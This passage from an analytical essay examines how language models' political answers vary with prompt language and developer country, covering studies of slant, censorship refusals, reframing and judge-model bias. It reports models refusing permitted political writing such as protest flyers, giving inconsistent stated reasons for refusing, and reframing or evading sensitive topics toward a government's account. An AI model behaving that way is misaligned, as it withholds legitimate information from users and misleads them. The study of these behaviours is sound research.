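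A third possibility is that the model is weaker in one language. Most Western models are trained on far more English than Chinese. In Chinese, such a model may give fewer details about a protest and use stock phrases instead, which in politics are often official ones. If this explanation is right, answers should differ between the two languages on harmless topics as well as sensitive ones. The difference should also shrink as models improve and be smallest in models from Chinese companies, which have the most Chinese text to train on.

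Finally, the two languages may call for different registers, or styles that suit an occasion. A request for a report on a government policy may produce something like an official announcement in Chinese and a newspaper analysis in English. In TechCrunch's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*, Geoffrey Rockwell, a professor of digital humanities, makes the related point that Chinese speakers may criticise their government less directly, which an AI translation can miss. If register is the cause, Chinese answers should sound warmer about most subjects, including foreign governments, and the facts should change less than the tone.

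These explanations overlap because a model also learns registers from its source texts, but they predict different results when a researcher changes the script, names a country or asks about a topic on which the Chinese government has no position.

### Sixty issues from American and Chinese news

In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) compared the effects of language and origin directly. They collected 13,374 news articles, grouped them by topic with software and chose 60 issues, 30 from American coverage of China and 30 from Chinese coverage of the United States. The issues include Xi Jinping's approach to governance and the American plan to annex Greenland.

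Lim and Röttger inserted each issue into 100 ordinary writing requests, such as a letter to a boss or the plot of a novel. Using three framings of each issue and two languages, they gave each model 36,000 prompts. They tested two American models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3. A judge model (a language model that scores other models' answers) sorted the texts into six categories: only positive about the issue, mostly positive, neutral or balanced, mostly negative, only negative, and refusal.

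Lim and Röttger compared sets of texts using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions lie from their average and is zero when they are identical. The language effect is the divergence between English and Chinese prompts with the models' origin held constant. The origin effect is the divergence between American and Chinese models with the language held constant. On average, the language effect was 0.0663 and the origin effect was 0.0559.

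The difference between the two averages is statistically significant (p = 0.04) but small, about an eighth of a standard deviation. Language had the larger effect on 29 of the 60 issues, and origin on the other 31. Those 29 include 19 of the 30 issues about China but only 10 of the 30 about the United States. The table shows some of the extremes and a few ordinary cases.

| Issue | Language effect | Origin effect |
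|---|---|---|
| Chinese foreign influence campaigns | 0.348 | 0.104 |
| China's approach to Covid-19 | 0.229 | 0.021 |
| Xi Jinping's approach to governance | 0.224 | 0.088 |
| China's push for technological self-reliance | 0.211 | 0.010 |
| Treatment of Uyghurs in China | 0.172 | 0.467 |
| China's control over Tibet | 0.167 | 0.414 |
| US policy on Taiwan | 0.091 | 0.099 |
| US influence in Latin America | 0.021 | 0.096 |
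| Trade between the US and China | 0.015 | 0.021 |

The paper's abstract describes language as the dominant influence on China-related issues, especially those about sovereignty and human rights. But in the paper's own figures for Tibet and the Uyghurs, both state-sensitive topics, language had a large effect and origin had one more than twice as large. Language dominates more clearly on subjects such as Covid-19 and technology policy.

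Some of the largest language effects may come partly from the wording. In English, "influence campaigns" suggests covert manipulation. The Chinese version, 对外影响力运动, reads more like a drive to increase China's influence abroad, which is easy to praise. The phrase for Xi's approach to governance, 治国之道 (roughly "the way of governing a country"), sounds literary and slightly admiring. Lim and Röttger translated the issues by hand and used only one version of each. For every issue about China, the Chinese text was the translation, so a translator's choices could affect that whole group in the same direction.

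The categories show which way the answers differ between the two languages, which the divergence does not. The models were more critical of China and more favourable to the United States in English, and generally the reverse in Chinese. On Xi's approach to governance, GPT-4o mini wrote mostly neutral texts in English and mostly supportive ones in Chinese.

Weak ability in Chinese cannot easily explain this, because the Chinese models shifted the most. On issues about China, the association between prompt language and category (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1) was 0.15 for Llama, 0.28 for GPT-4o mini, 0.32 for DeepSeek and 0.36 for Qwen.

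A warmer tone in Chinese probably explains part of the shift, since all four models wrote more purely positive texts in that language on both the American and the Chinese issues. But the share of mostly negative texts on the American issues also rose, from 12% to 21% for DeepSeek and from 13% to 24% for Qwen, while it barely changed for the two American models. A warmer tone alone would not explain that increase.

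### Telling a model where it works

An October 2026 audit by Vals AI, a company that tests language models, offers more direct evidence about location. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked models from several countries hundreds of open questions about China and scored the answers from −1 to +1. An answer counted as pro-China if it agreed with official positions, described the government favourably by Western liberal-democratic standards or sided with government authority.

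The questions came in English, Russian, Spanish, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, the script used mainly in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Most models, including the American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. This result, like the weak effect of Portuguese in the audit of US–China tensions, suggests that using a language other than English is not enough to produce the shift. The differences between languages were much larger in the Chinese models than in the American ones.

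Ozerov then added a standing instruction, or system prompt, to tell the model that a company was using it internally. Some versions also gave the company's location as the United States, mainland China, Russia or Taiwan. Some models gave answers more favourable to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States. Naming the United States generally reduced the pro-China lean.

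This supports part of the location explanation, since information about a place can change a model's political answers even when the language stays the same. It doesn't show that a Chinese prompt works by suggesting a place. To test that, an auditor needs to name the same place in both languages and measure the remaining gap. Suppose a model scores 0.1 in English and 0.5 in Chinese. If the scores become 0.0 and 0.1 when both prompts mention a company in Chicago, most of the original gap came from the location the model inferred from the language. If they become 0.0 and 0.4, most of the gap has another cause. A company's location may also suggest what the employer wants to hear, not only where the user is.

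Evidence from users' stated nationality gives less support to the location explanation. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models respond to international conflicts, compared answers to users from opposing countries. Depending on the model, 12% to 33% of the paired answers shifted toward the user's country and 7% to 23% shifted away from it. The net shift was significant only for Qwen3.5-397B, with 21% shifting toward the user's country and 9% away. Both Qwen models also gave softer answers to a user from the aggressor's country than to a neutral user. Nationality therefore has some effect, but models seldom adjust their answers consistently to please the user.

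A model can also infer where a user comes from and still give an unsuitable answer, as *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) reports. In one example, the user bought a thermometer from the French retailer Fnac, so the model should give the temperature in Celsius. An auditor of political answers should check both whether a model infers the user's location and whether it uses that inference. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) tests the first by asking "In which city do I most likely live?" with Chicago and Istanbul as options. If a model picks the local city but its political answers don't change when the prompt states another location, its guess about where the user lives isn't affecting those answers.

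### Scripts and base models

Comparing Simplified and Traditional Chinese is a useful test because the two scripts write largely the same language. Model ability and register should differ less between them than between Chinese and English, while the source texts and the user's likely location differ a great deal. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) shows that ChatGPT, an American product, could answer differently in the two scripts when asked for information about the Uyghurs. Ozerov found slightly more pro-China answers in Simplified Chinese when models replied freely, and a much larger difference in a multiple-choice format.

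The source-text and location explanations both predict this result. The effect is small in free replies, but that doesn't rule out either explanation, because a model may transfer what it learned in one script to the other.

Base models help separate the two, since nobody has trained them to adapt to a user. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) described conflicts between two countries to seven open models, before and after post-training, and asked which side had acted more justifiably. All seven base models were more favourable to China when prompted in Chinese. Two of these results are doubtful, because Mistral's base model hardly used the answer options and GLM's may already have had some post-training. The other five shifted by 0.06 to 0.32 log-odds, which is small, since a value of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for the favoured country.

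After post-training, five of the seven models still shifted toward China when prompted in Chinese, and two shifted away. The average shift was not reliably larger than in the base models (p = 0.66). This is consistent with a modest shift coming from the source texts and post-training changing it differently in each model. However, the Chinese scenarios imitated the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, while the French ones imitated Agence France-Presse, so the style of the prompts could have produced some of the shift, even in the base models.

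The effect also appears with French prompts. After post-training, the French model Mistral was unfavourable to France in English (−1.46) and mildly favourable in French (+0.45). The size of the change is uncertain because Mistral rarely answered the English questions with one of the two options.

### Authoritarian leaders in English and Mandarin

Chinese prompts should have little effect on how a model judges the leader of Libya or Peru if they only bring out Beijing's positions. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of attitudes in five American models, two Chinese models and the French Ministral-8B, using three instruments, each in English and Mandarin.

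The first questionnaire was the F-scale, a set of 30 statements that psychologists published in 1950 to measure authoritarian attitudes. One statement is that an insult to our honour should always be punished. Every model agreed with the statements more in Mandarin than in English, and the difference was significant for four models, none of them Chinese. This is weak evidence about attitudes, because agreeing with any item on the original F-scale counts as authoritarian, so a model that is simply more likely to agree in Mandarin would also score higher.

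For the second test, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted 39 questions from opinion surveys and used them to ask eight models about the leaders of 197 countries. They scored the answers from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable). All eight models rated authoritarian leaders higher in Mandarin than in English, by 0.17 on average. But democratic leaders also scored higher in Mandarin, by 0.10 on average. About three fifths of the increase for authoritarian leaders was therefore part of a general increase for all leaders, which could come from register or from a different use of the answer scale.

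The gap between democratic and authoritarian leaders is a better measure, because a general change of tone cancels out. It narrowed in six of the eight models:

| Model | Developer country | Gap in English | Gap in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | France | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek V3 | China | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-235B | China | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | US | 0.15 | 0.10 |
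| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Grok 3 Beta | US | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | US | 0.14 | 0.15 |

The figures for Claude and Grok are less reliable because both refused many questions. More of the gap disappeared for the two Chinese models than for the average American model, but the most disappeared for the French model, Ministral. Small models often have weaker Chinese, and Ministral is by far the smallest model whose size is stated, so weak Chinese may explain its result better than politics does.

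The third test asked for a role model from each of 222 nationalities, without mentioning politics. The models named political figures 38% of the time in English and 45% in Mandarin. Of those figures, 36% were authoritarian in English and 42% in Mandarin. The answers included Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad. In a smaller experiment, defining "role model" as someone with a positive social influence reduced the share of authoritarian figures but did not eliminate them. Models seem to interpret "role model" partly as someone important.

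### When a language shift belongs to the imprint

A shift that all models share matters to users. A Chinese speaker in Singapore who asks an American model about Xi Jinping may get a more flattering text than a neighbour who asks in English. By definition, though, such a shift is not an origin imprint. Let $s_C$ be the shift from English to Chinese in the Chinese models and $s_A$ the shift in the American models. If $G$ is the gap between the two groups in a given language, then

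$$G_{\text{Chinese}} - G_{\text{English}} = s_C - s_A$$

The part of the shift that both groups share cancels out.

Models appear to share much of the language effect. Amayuelas and colleagues removed one of their eleven models at a time and predicted its pattern across languages and topics from the other ten. The predicted and actual patterns had an average correlation of 0.61, or about 0.9 after correcting for noise. Nearly all of the language effect depended on the topic, so an auditor cannot subtract a fixed amount for Chinese. The wording may account for part of the shared pattern, because every model received the same translated phrases. Replacing one word in the prompt with a near-synonym moved the texts by 0.163 points, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model.

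One objection is that even a shift shared by Chinese and American models can have a national cause. If a government censors the press and every developer trains on what remains, that government has influenced American models too. This influence may matter more in practice, since a customer cannot avoid it by choosing an American supplier. But it comes from the language of the training text rather than the developer's country. An American company building Qwen would also have trained it on censored Chinese text, so the effect cancels out when models are compared by country of origin.

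A larger shift in the Chinese models than in the others widens the gap between them when the questions are in Chinese. The developer's country could plausibly cause such a shift. Chinese companies may train on more domestic text, and their regulator gives them most reason to adjust the answers that the Chinese public sees, which are mostly in Chinese. Lim and Röttger's results fit this account. On issues about China, the association between a model's origin and the category of its texts was 0.11 in English and 0.22 in Chinese. For the treatment of Uyghurs, it was 0.60 in English and 0.94 in Chinese.

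However, a larger shift can have nonpolitical causes. A Chinese model may follow the conventions of Chinese writing more closely because it is better at Chinese, and the imprint is defined with ability held constant, so that difference would not count as part of it. A ceiling on scores can also hide a difference or reverse it. In Bladon and Bent's test, Qwen's score was already +2.91 in English and fell to +1.92 in Chinese, so the model with the clearest pro-China position became less pro-China in Chinese. Lim and Röttger tested only two models per country, so company policy may explain their result.

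Which group of models shifts more between languages can depend on whether the change is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* reports that the share of state-aligned answers rose from 7.1% in English to 18.7% in Chinese for the Chinese models, and from 1.6% to 6.4% for the others. The Chinese models had the larger increase in percentage points (11.6 against 4.8), but the other models had the larger proportional increase, with their share quadrupling while the Chinese models' share rose to 2.6 times its English level. The study's test, which compares odds, found no reliable difference between the two groups' shifts (p = 0.23).

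Percentage points work well for measuring the effect on users, because they show how many more slanted answers people receive. Odds may work better for studying the mechanism, if language multiplies a tendency that each model already has. An auditor should choose the scale before seeing the results and report the gap between models from different countries separately for each language. Here the gap was 5.5 percentage points in English and 12.3 in Chinese, so an average would be inaccurate for both groups of users.

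## Refusals and evasions as missing data

A comparison of average scores uses only the questions that models answered, and the ones they decline are seldom a random sample. If a Chinese model won't discuss the 1989 Tiananmen protests in any language, the refusal may be the clearest sign of where its developer is based. It also leaves researchers without data on which position the model would have expressed.

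A refusal is a missing value when the claim is about which side models favour, but it is a complete observation when the claim is about how often they decline questions.

Survey statisticians ask why a value is missing. If a faulty server cuts off one reply in twenty at random, the remaining answers are still representative. If a model refuses more often on some topics, but its refusals within a topic don't depend on what it would have said, a researcher can still compare models topic by topic. Refusals bias even that comparison when they depend on the answer being withheld. China's rules make this likely because they forbid particular content, and a developer can comply by training a model to decline when its answer would break them.

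### What the withheld answers could change

Suppose two models get the same 100 questions about Chinese government policy. Model A refuses 36 and gives 16 pro-government answers. Model B refuses 2 and gives 20 pro-government answers. Which model looks more pro-government depends on how the researcher treats the refusals.

| Treatment of refusals | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 16 of 64 = 25% | 20 of 98 = 20% |
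| Count none as pro-government | 16% | 20% |
| Count all as pro-government | 52% | 22% |

Dropping the refusals assumes that the withheld answers would have resembled the others. A researcher who assumes nothing gets a range. Let $a$ be the share of all questions that received a pro-government answer and $r$ the share that the model refused. The share $s$ that would have been pro-government if the model had answered everything then satisfies

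$$a \le s \le a + r$$

Economists call these worst-case bounds. They are 16–52% for A and 20–22% for B, so the ranking is undetermined. Repeating the questions would not narrow the ranges, because their width is the refusal rate, not sampling error.

A would pass B if at least 7 of A's 36 withheld answers would have been pro-government, and would stay below B if at most 3 would have been, however B would have answered the two questions it refused. A quarter of the answers A gave were pro-government, and at the same rate 9 of the withheld answers would have been too. But the number could be close to zero if the developer trained A to refuse wherever it would otherwise criticise the government.

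A language model's refusal is less clearly a withheld opinion than a person's "no comment", because the answer the model would have given depends on which part of its training we imagine removing. Researchers can get substitute answers from a version retrained to stop refusing, such as Perplexity's R1-1776, but the retraining may also have changed the content of its answers.

Another option is to compare only the questions that both models answered. This makes their results comparable, but it removes the state-sensitive topics on which an imprint is most likely. Leaving out whole models, as one comparison based on the World Values Survey did, can distort a country's average.

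### 145 questions about Chinese politics

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) is the fullest measurement of refusals by developer country. Pan and Xu took 145 subjects from Human Rights Watch reports on China, events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Each question was a request to "tell me about" a person, event, law or organisation. They put the questions to four Chinese and five American models, normally in 100 separate conversations each. They counted a reply as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This rule agreed with human and machine evaluations more than 90% of the time.

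The table shows the results for questions in Chinese, with lengths in characters. For models that Pan and Xu tested at several levels of randomness, it shows the results at only one level.

| Model | Year | Refusals | Length, all replies | Length without refusals | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China) | 2023 | 60.2% | 172 | 337 | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 2025 | 36.5% | 279 | 386 | 21.5% |
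| Ernie Bot (China) | 2023 | 32.0% | 182 | 244 | 17.7% |
| ChatGLM (China) | 2023 | 9.9% | 422 | 447 | 8.6% |
| Llama 2 (US) | 2023 | 1.3% | 315 | 318 | – |
| Llama 2 uncensored (US) | 2023 | 2.8% | 319 | 328 | – |
| GPT-3.5 (US) | 2023 | 0.0% | 518 | 518 | 7.1% |
| GPT-4 (US) | 2023 | 1.6% | 387 | 390 | 10.7% |
| GPT-4o (US) | 2025 | 0.1% | 998 | 998 | 7.8% |

The difference in refusals is large, but the difference in answer length is less well supported. Pan and Xu found that, excluding refusals, the Chinese models' answers are still shorter on average, at 354 characters against 510 for the American models. But most of the remaining gap comes from GPT-4o. Without it, the American average is 389, and DeepSeek's answers are about as long as GPT-4's.

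A "completely inaccurate" reply fails to convey the key facts, for example that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. Some replies dispute the question, as when a Chinese model answered that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others leave out the main point, as in a description of internet regulation that never mentions the Great Firewall. A few are invented, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese nuclear weapons scientist.

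Refusals distort this measure too. The percentages appear to be shares of all replies, including refusals, which would explain why BaiChuan looks about as accurate as the GPT models. If so, about 21% of the answers BaiChuan did give were completely inaccurate, compared with about 34% for DeepSeek and between 7% and 11% for the GPT models.

To test whether Chinese models are generally weaker or more cautious, Pan and Xu marked 30 of the 145 questions as less sensitive. The topics of these questions include Xi Jinping, China's law against domestic violence and George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Chinese models refused them much less often than the rest, and their answers were about as long as those of the American models other than GPT-4o. General weakness or caution would have affected both sets of questions. The test is less decisive about whether censored training data explains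 the refusals. Pan and Xu checked that information on the 30 topics was available on Baidu, the Chinese search engine, so a developer that relied on the Chinese internet would have had more text on these topics than on the others.

Every model except Ernie Bot, which answered only in Chinese, refused more in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between the Chinese and American models. If the Chinese-language training text were the only cause, asking in English should have removed most of the refusals. However, the English wording is sometimes more provocative. The Chinese questionnaire uses the terms "June Fourth incident" (六四事件) and "internet commentators" (网络评论员), while the English one uses the Tiananmen "protests and massacre" and the "50 Cent Party", a mocking name for the same commentators. The blunter wording may have raised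 refusals in English and made the effect of language look smaller.

The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before the rules of August 2023 took effect, and it refused far less than the other three Chinese models. That is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown this. ChatGLM also has academic origins, and it is a single model.

### Newer models

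Pan and Xu compiled their questions in June 2023, and seven of their nine models date from that year. Later audits still find heavy restriction. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports a test that the company Interpretic AI ran in October 2026. Interpretic asked Qwen3.8-27B 113 sensitive questions in Chinese, and a judge model rated 98 of the answers (87%) as censored. For a version that Interpretic had edited to remove the censorship, the count was 4. These figures aren't comparable with the refusal rates in the table, since an answer can be censored without being a refusal. Interpretic also publishes the edited model, so it has an interest in showing a large contrast, and it does not name the judge or report any human checks.

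The German AI company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics in September 2026. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) ("Chinese AI sometimes answers with propaganda, at other times prefers to refuse"), the models gave balanced answers in only 17% to 41% of cases. In the rest, they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which asked 17 models about Taiwan's sovereignty, found a similar mixture among Chinese models, some of which refused completely while others repeated the Communist Party's account. An audit that counted only refusals would put these two kinds of model at opposite ends of its scale, although both withhold the same view of Taiwan from the user.

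Even an empty reply needs interpretation, because it may be a refusal rather than a technical fault. SpeechMap, a public project that tests what models will write, got many errors from Alibaba's commercial Qwen-Max and interpreted them as a further layer of censorship. In manual tests, Pan and Xu saw Ernie Bot end a conversation, suggest another topic and delete the exchange. An audit program that discards failed requests would miss both kinds of behavior.

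### From refusing to reframing

*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* provides the clearest evidence that refusals can fall while control of the content remains. The study tested seven Chinese models and two others, Mistral's Pixtral and Meta's Llama 3.2, on 200 politically sensitive or related images. It also included altered versions of some images and, for 52 subjects, prompts that gave only a name. Judge models marked each of the 21,708 replies separately for refusal and for framing that favours the Chinese government's account.

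| Models | Prompt language | State-aligned framing | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | English | 7.1% | 5.2% |
| Chinese | Chinese | 18.7% | 4.1% |
| Others | English | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| Others | Chinese | 6.4% | 1.0% |

The Chinese models' refusal rate was only 1.6 points higher than the other models' in English and 3.1 points higher in Chinese, but the gaps in framing are three to four times as large. Language also matters about as much as origin here, so Pan and Xu's finding that origin outweighs language holds for refusals but may not hold for the slant of answers. The size of the origin gap is uncertain. The Chinese models' framing rate was 3.2 times that of the others according to one judge model and 1.6 times according to the other, and with only two non-Chinese models, the difference was not statistically significant at the model level.

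As in Pan and Xu's study, the gap was concentrated on sensitive subjects. On images with a record of censorship, the Chinese models produced state-aligned framing in 18.4% of replies and the other models in 5.9%. On politically related but officially acceptable images, such as the standard portrait of Mao, the rates were 3.5% and 0.4%.

The most common technique was to substitute something harmless. Answers described a column of tanks near Tiananmen as a "military parade" and a detention facility in Xinjiang as a vocational training centre. A search for refusal phrases caught 73% of the refusals but only 4.6% of the reframed answers.

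Four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models show the change over time.

| Model | Release | Refusals | State-aligned framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | August 2024 | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | January 2025 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | September 2025 | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | November 2025 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Anyone who tracked only refusals would have concluded that Qwen had become about twice as open. The comparison covers four models from one company, too few to establish a trend (p = 0.083), and the models also differ in size and design. Better image recognition could explain part of the rise in reframing, since a model can't reframe an image of the man in front of the tanks if it doesn't recognise him, and newer models probably recognise more.

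The models still refuse some prompts. When the prompt named the subject in text without an image, they refused 25.0% of the time and used state-aligned framing in 36.5% of replies. Text-only prompts are closer to how most people use a chatbot than requests to describe a photograph.

Evasion is harder to handle than refusal because it is harder to recognise as missing data. The bounds in the example of models A and B work because the researcher knows which 36 answers are missing. If model A had replied to those 36 questions with polite paragraphs about something else, many scoring systems would have recorded 36 neutral answers and placed A near the centre. The replies in the CEIAS study that turned from another country to China are evasions of this kind, and a search for refusals would have missed them. The Vals AI audit also found that refusal was not the main form of pro-China lean. An auditor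 therefore needs at least four categories: answers on one side, answers on the other, balanced answers, and replies that avoid the question, whether or not they openly refuse.

### American models that won't criticise governments

Pan and Xu asked only about China. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) covers ten countries and makes it harder to treat refusals as a sign of a model's origin. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, and its money comes from a trust that Meta funds. The study included Meta's Llama, but the Board states that Meta had no role in the research.

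In March 2026 the Board's researchers asked eight American models and two from DeepSeek for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about the leaders and institutions of each of ten countries. They asked in English from an Australian internet address, and repeated each request five times. Five of the countries (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no such laws or barely enforce them. The researchers counted a flyer that praised its target or stayed neutral as a refusal, which is a wider definition than Pan and Xu's.

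Overall, the models refused 34% of the requests about restrictive countries and 14% of those about permissive ones. The report gives both rates for eight of the ten models.

| Model | Developer country | Permissive countries | Restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | US | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | US | 1% | 30% |
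| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | US | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | US | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | US | 0% | 0% |

Judging from the overall rates, the American models refused about 34% of the requests about restrictive countries on average, slightly more than the two DeepSeek models. Claude Sonnet and Llama declined all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, and Gemini 3 Pro declined three. All three models produced every flyer requested against Donald Trump. Claude sometimes said that it did not make such material about any political leader, although it did so in other replies, so a model's stated reason for refusing is poor evidence of the actual cause.

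Among the permissive countries, models refused requests about Taiwan most often. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of them, compared with 47.5% of those about the other four countries. The report's table on Taiwan seems to swap the labels of its Google and DeepSeek rows, because its figures match the rates in the text only when the labels are switched back. With that correction, DeepSeek-V3.2 refused 25% of the requests about Taiwan and 2.6% of those about the other four. Chinese censorship would be unlikely to make models reluctant to criticise Taiwan's authorities, so the models may be treating Taiwan as a sensitive topic in general.

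A refusal to criticise a government is therefore weak evidence of where a model comes from. Refusals separated the two groups much better in Pan and Xu's study, probably because the task was different. American models almost always supplied facts about a dissident when asked, but several refused to write a protest flyer. These refusals may be meant to protect the user or to avoid breaking local law, but the Board says it cannot determine the cause.

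When DeepSeek answered, its answers stood out from those of the other models. The researchers also asked yes-or-no questions about whether the authorities had done a good job, deserved support or gave people good reasons to protest. Each model received 60 such requests per country. The bounds show whether refusals could change the ranking on China.

| Model | Answers given | Favourable to Chinese authorities | Possible share of all 60 |
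|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60 | 60 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56 | 47 | 78–85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31 | 1 | 2–50% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 60 | 1 | 2% |

Claude left almost half of the questions unanswered, but unlike in the invented example, the refusals can't overturn the result. Even if all the missing answers had favoured the Chinese authorities, Claude would still rank below both DeepSeek models. However, "favourable" answers include advice not to protest, which may reflect concern for the user's safety. Among the answers advising against protest in restrictive countries, 57% mentioned risk, compared with 12% in permissive ones. Safety can't explain why DeepSeek-V3.2 also answered that the Chinese authorities had done a good job and deserved support.

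The Board's averages across all ten models are more fragile. Models declined 41% of the opinion questions for both groups of countries, but the refusals may not cancel out, because Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Flash rarely gave an opinion while Grok, Llama and the DeepSeek models nearly always did. The finding that models discourage protest against restrictive governments comes mainly from Llama and DeepSeek. An average over answers gives the most weight to the models that answer most, so an auditor should calculate a result for each model and then average those results.

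### Avoidance and leaning as two traits

A statistical model can treat the willingness to answer and the direction of the answers as separate traits. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) did this with item response theory, which estimates a respondent's trait from many answers and allows some questions to be harder or more informative than others. The researchers had six language models respond freely to 105 statements about American politics, 105 times each. Another language model sorted the replies into four grades of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

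The first stage models avoidance. The probability that a model refuses question $i$ is

$$P(\text{refusal}_i) = \frac{e^{\alpha_i(\theta_1 - \beta_i)}}{1 + e^{\alpha_i(\theta_1 - \beta_i)}}$$

(The paper has a minus sign in the denominator, evidently a misprint, since the formula would then not give a probability.) $\theta_1$ is the model's general tendency to avoid questions, and $\beta_i$ is the level of that tendency at which a model refuses question $i$ half the time. A sensitive question has a low $\beta$. $\alpha_i$ is how sharply the question separates models that tend to refuse from models that tend to answer. With $\alpha = 2$, a model at $\theta_1 = 0$ refuses a question with $\beta = 1$ about 12% of the time and one with $\beta = -1$ about 88% of the time.

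The second stage uses only the replies that took a side and estimates a separate trait, $\theta_2$, for left or right leaning. It applies a similar curve to each step between neighbouring answers. The step from "agree" to "strongly agree" can therefore be larger on one question than on another.

Wachter and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 avoided taking a position in 92.6% of its replies, and a small Llama 3.2 model did so in 55.0%. Versions that they had retrained on left-wing or right-wing material avoided it in 0.4% to 12.6%. When the two original models did take a position, their leaning was between those of their retrained versions. The researchers conclude that earlier tests made ordinary models look more ideological than they are by forcing them to choose.

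The result on avoidance is convincing for these old models, but the result on leaning is much less convincing. GPT-3.5's position is estimated from about 7% of its replies, so the worst-case bounds on the share of left-wing answers would be 93 points wide. Estimating the second stage separately means assuming that refusals are not systematically related to leaning. A joint model could estimate how strongly $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are related, but it would need many more than six language models.

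The first stage is more useful for questions about origin because it can separate general caution from caution about particular topics. An auditor can let $\beta_i$ differ between Chinese and American models, which tests refusals for differential item functioning. Suppose that for a question about Tiananmen, $\beta$ is −1 for Chinese models and 1 for American models. A Chinese model with $\theta_1 = 0$ and an American model with $\theta_1 = 2$ would then both refuse it 88% of the time. On a question about pensions with $\beta = 1$ for both groups, the American model would still refuse 88% of the time, but the Chinese model would refuse only 12% of the time.

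## Who scores the answers, and what counts as neutral

A computer can score a multiple-choice answer by looking up the option, but scoring a paragraph about Taiwan requires reading it to decide whether it takes a side. Audits with thousands of such paragraphs usually use a language model as the judge. The judge model's own country of origin may influence its scores too.

### How a judge can create or hide a gap

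Suppose a judge reads 100 answers from a Chinese model and 100 from an American one, and flags those that are slanted toward Beijing. Let $\pi$ be the share of a model's answers that really are slanted, $s$ the share of slanted answers that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of unslanted answers that it flags by mistake. The judge then flags

$$s\,\pi + f\,(1 - \pi)$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same for both models, the measured gap is $(s - f)$ times the real one, so the judge's errors make a real difference look smaller but don't create a false one. But if the judge's error rates depend on which model wrote the answer, the measured gap can be partly or wholly false.

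An American judge might mistake the stiff prose of Chinese official documents for propaganda even when the content is neutral. A Chinese judge might make the opposite mistake and read some official phrases as ordinary language.

| Judge | Model | Really slanted | Caught | Flagged by mistake | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | Chinese | 20 | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| American | American | 20 | 18 | 4 | 22 |
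| Chinese | Chinese | 30 | 18 | 7 | 25 |
| Chinese | American | 20 | 17 | 8 | 25 |

The American judge's scores show an 8-point gap between two equally slanted models, while the Chinese judge's scores show no gap where the real gap is 10 points. The nationalities are only examples, since an American judge could miss American assumptions for the same reason.

A judge may also prefer text that resembles its own. In *Attempting to Quantify Chinese Bias in Open Source LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored as the least biased model, which the author attributes to its close relation to the judge. The post then treats Mistral's model as the unbiased control, but that model's neutrality is also an assumption.

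### One judge from one country

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) relied on a single American judge in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)*. The researchers, from Taiwan AI Labs and Taiwan's National Defense University, took 1,200 news stories from a platform that tracks online trolls. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to turn each story into a general question without names, places or dates. A report of factory layoffs, for example, might become a question about the social effects of corporate downsizing. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high answered every question in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English.

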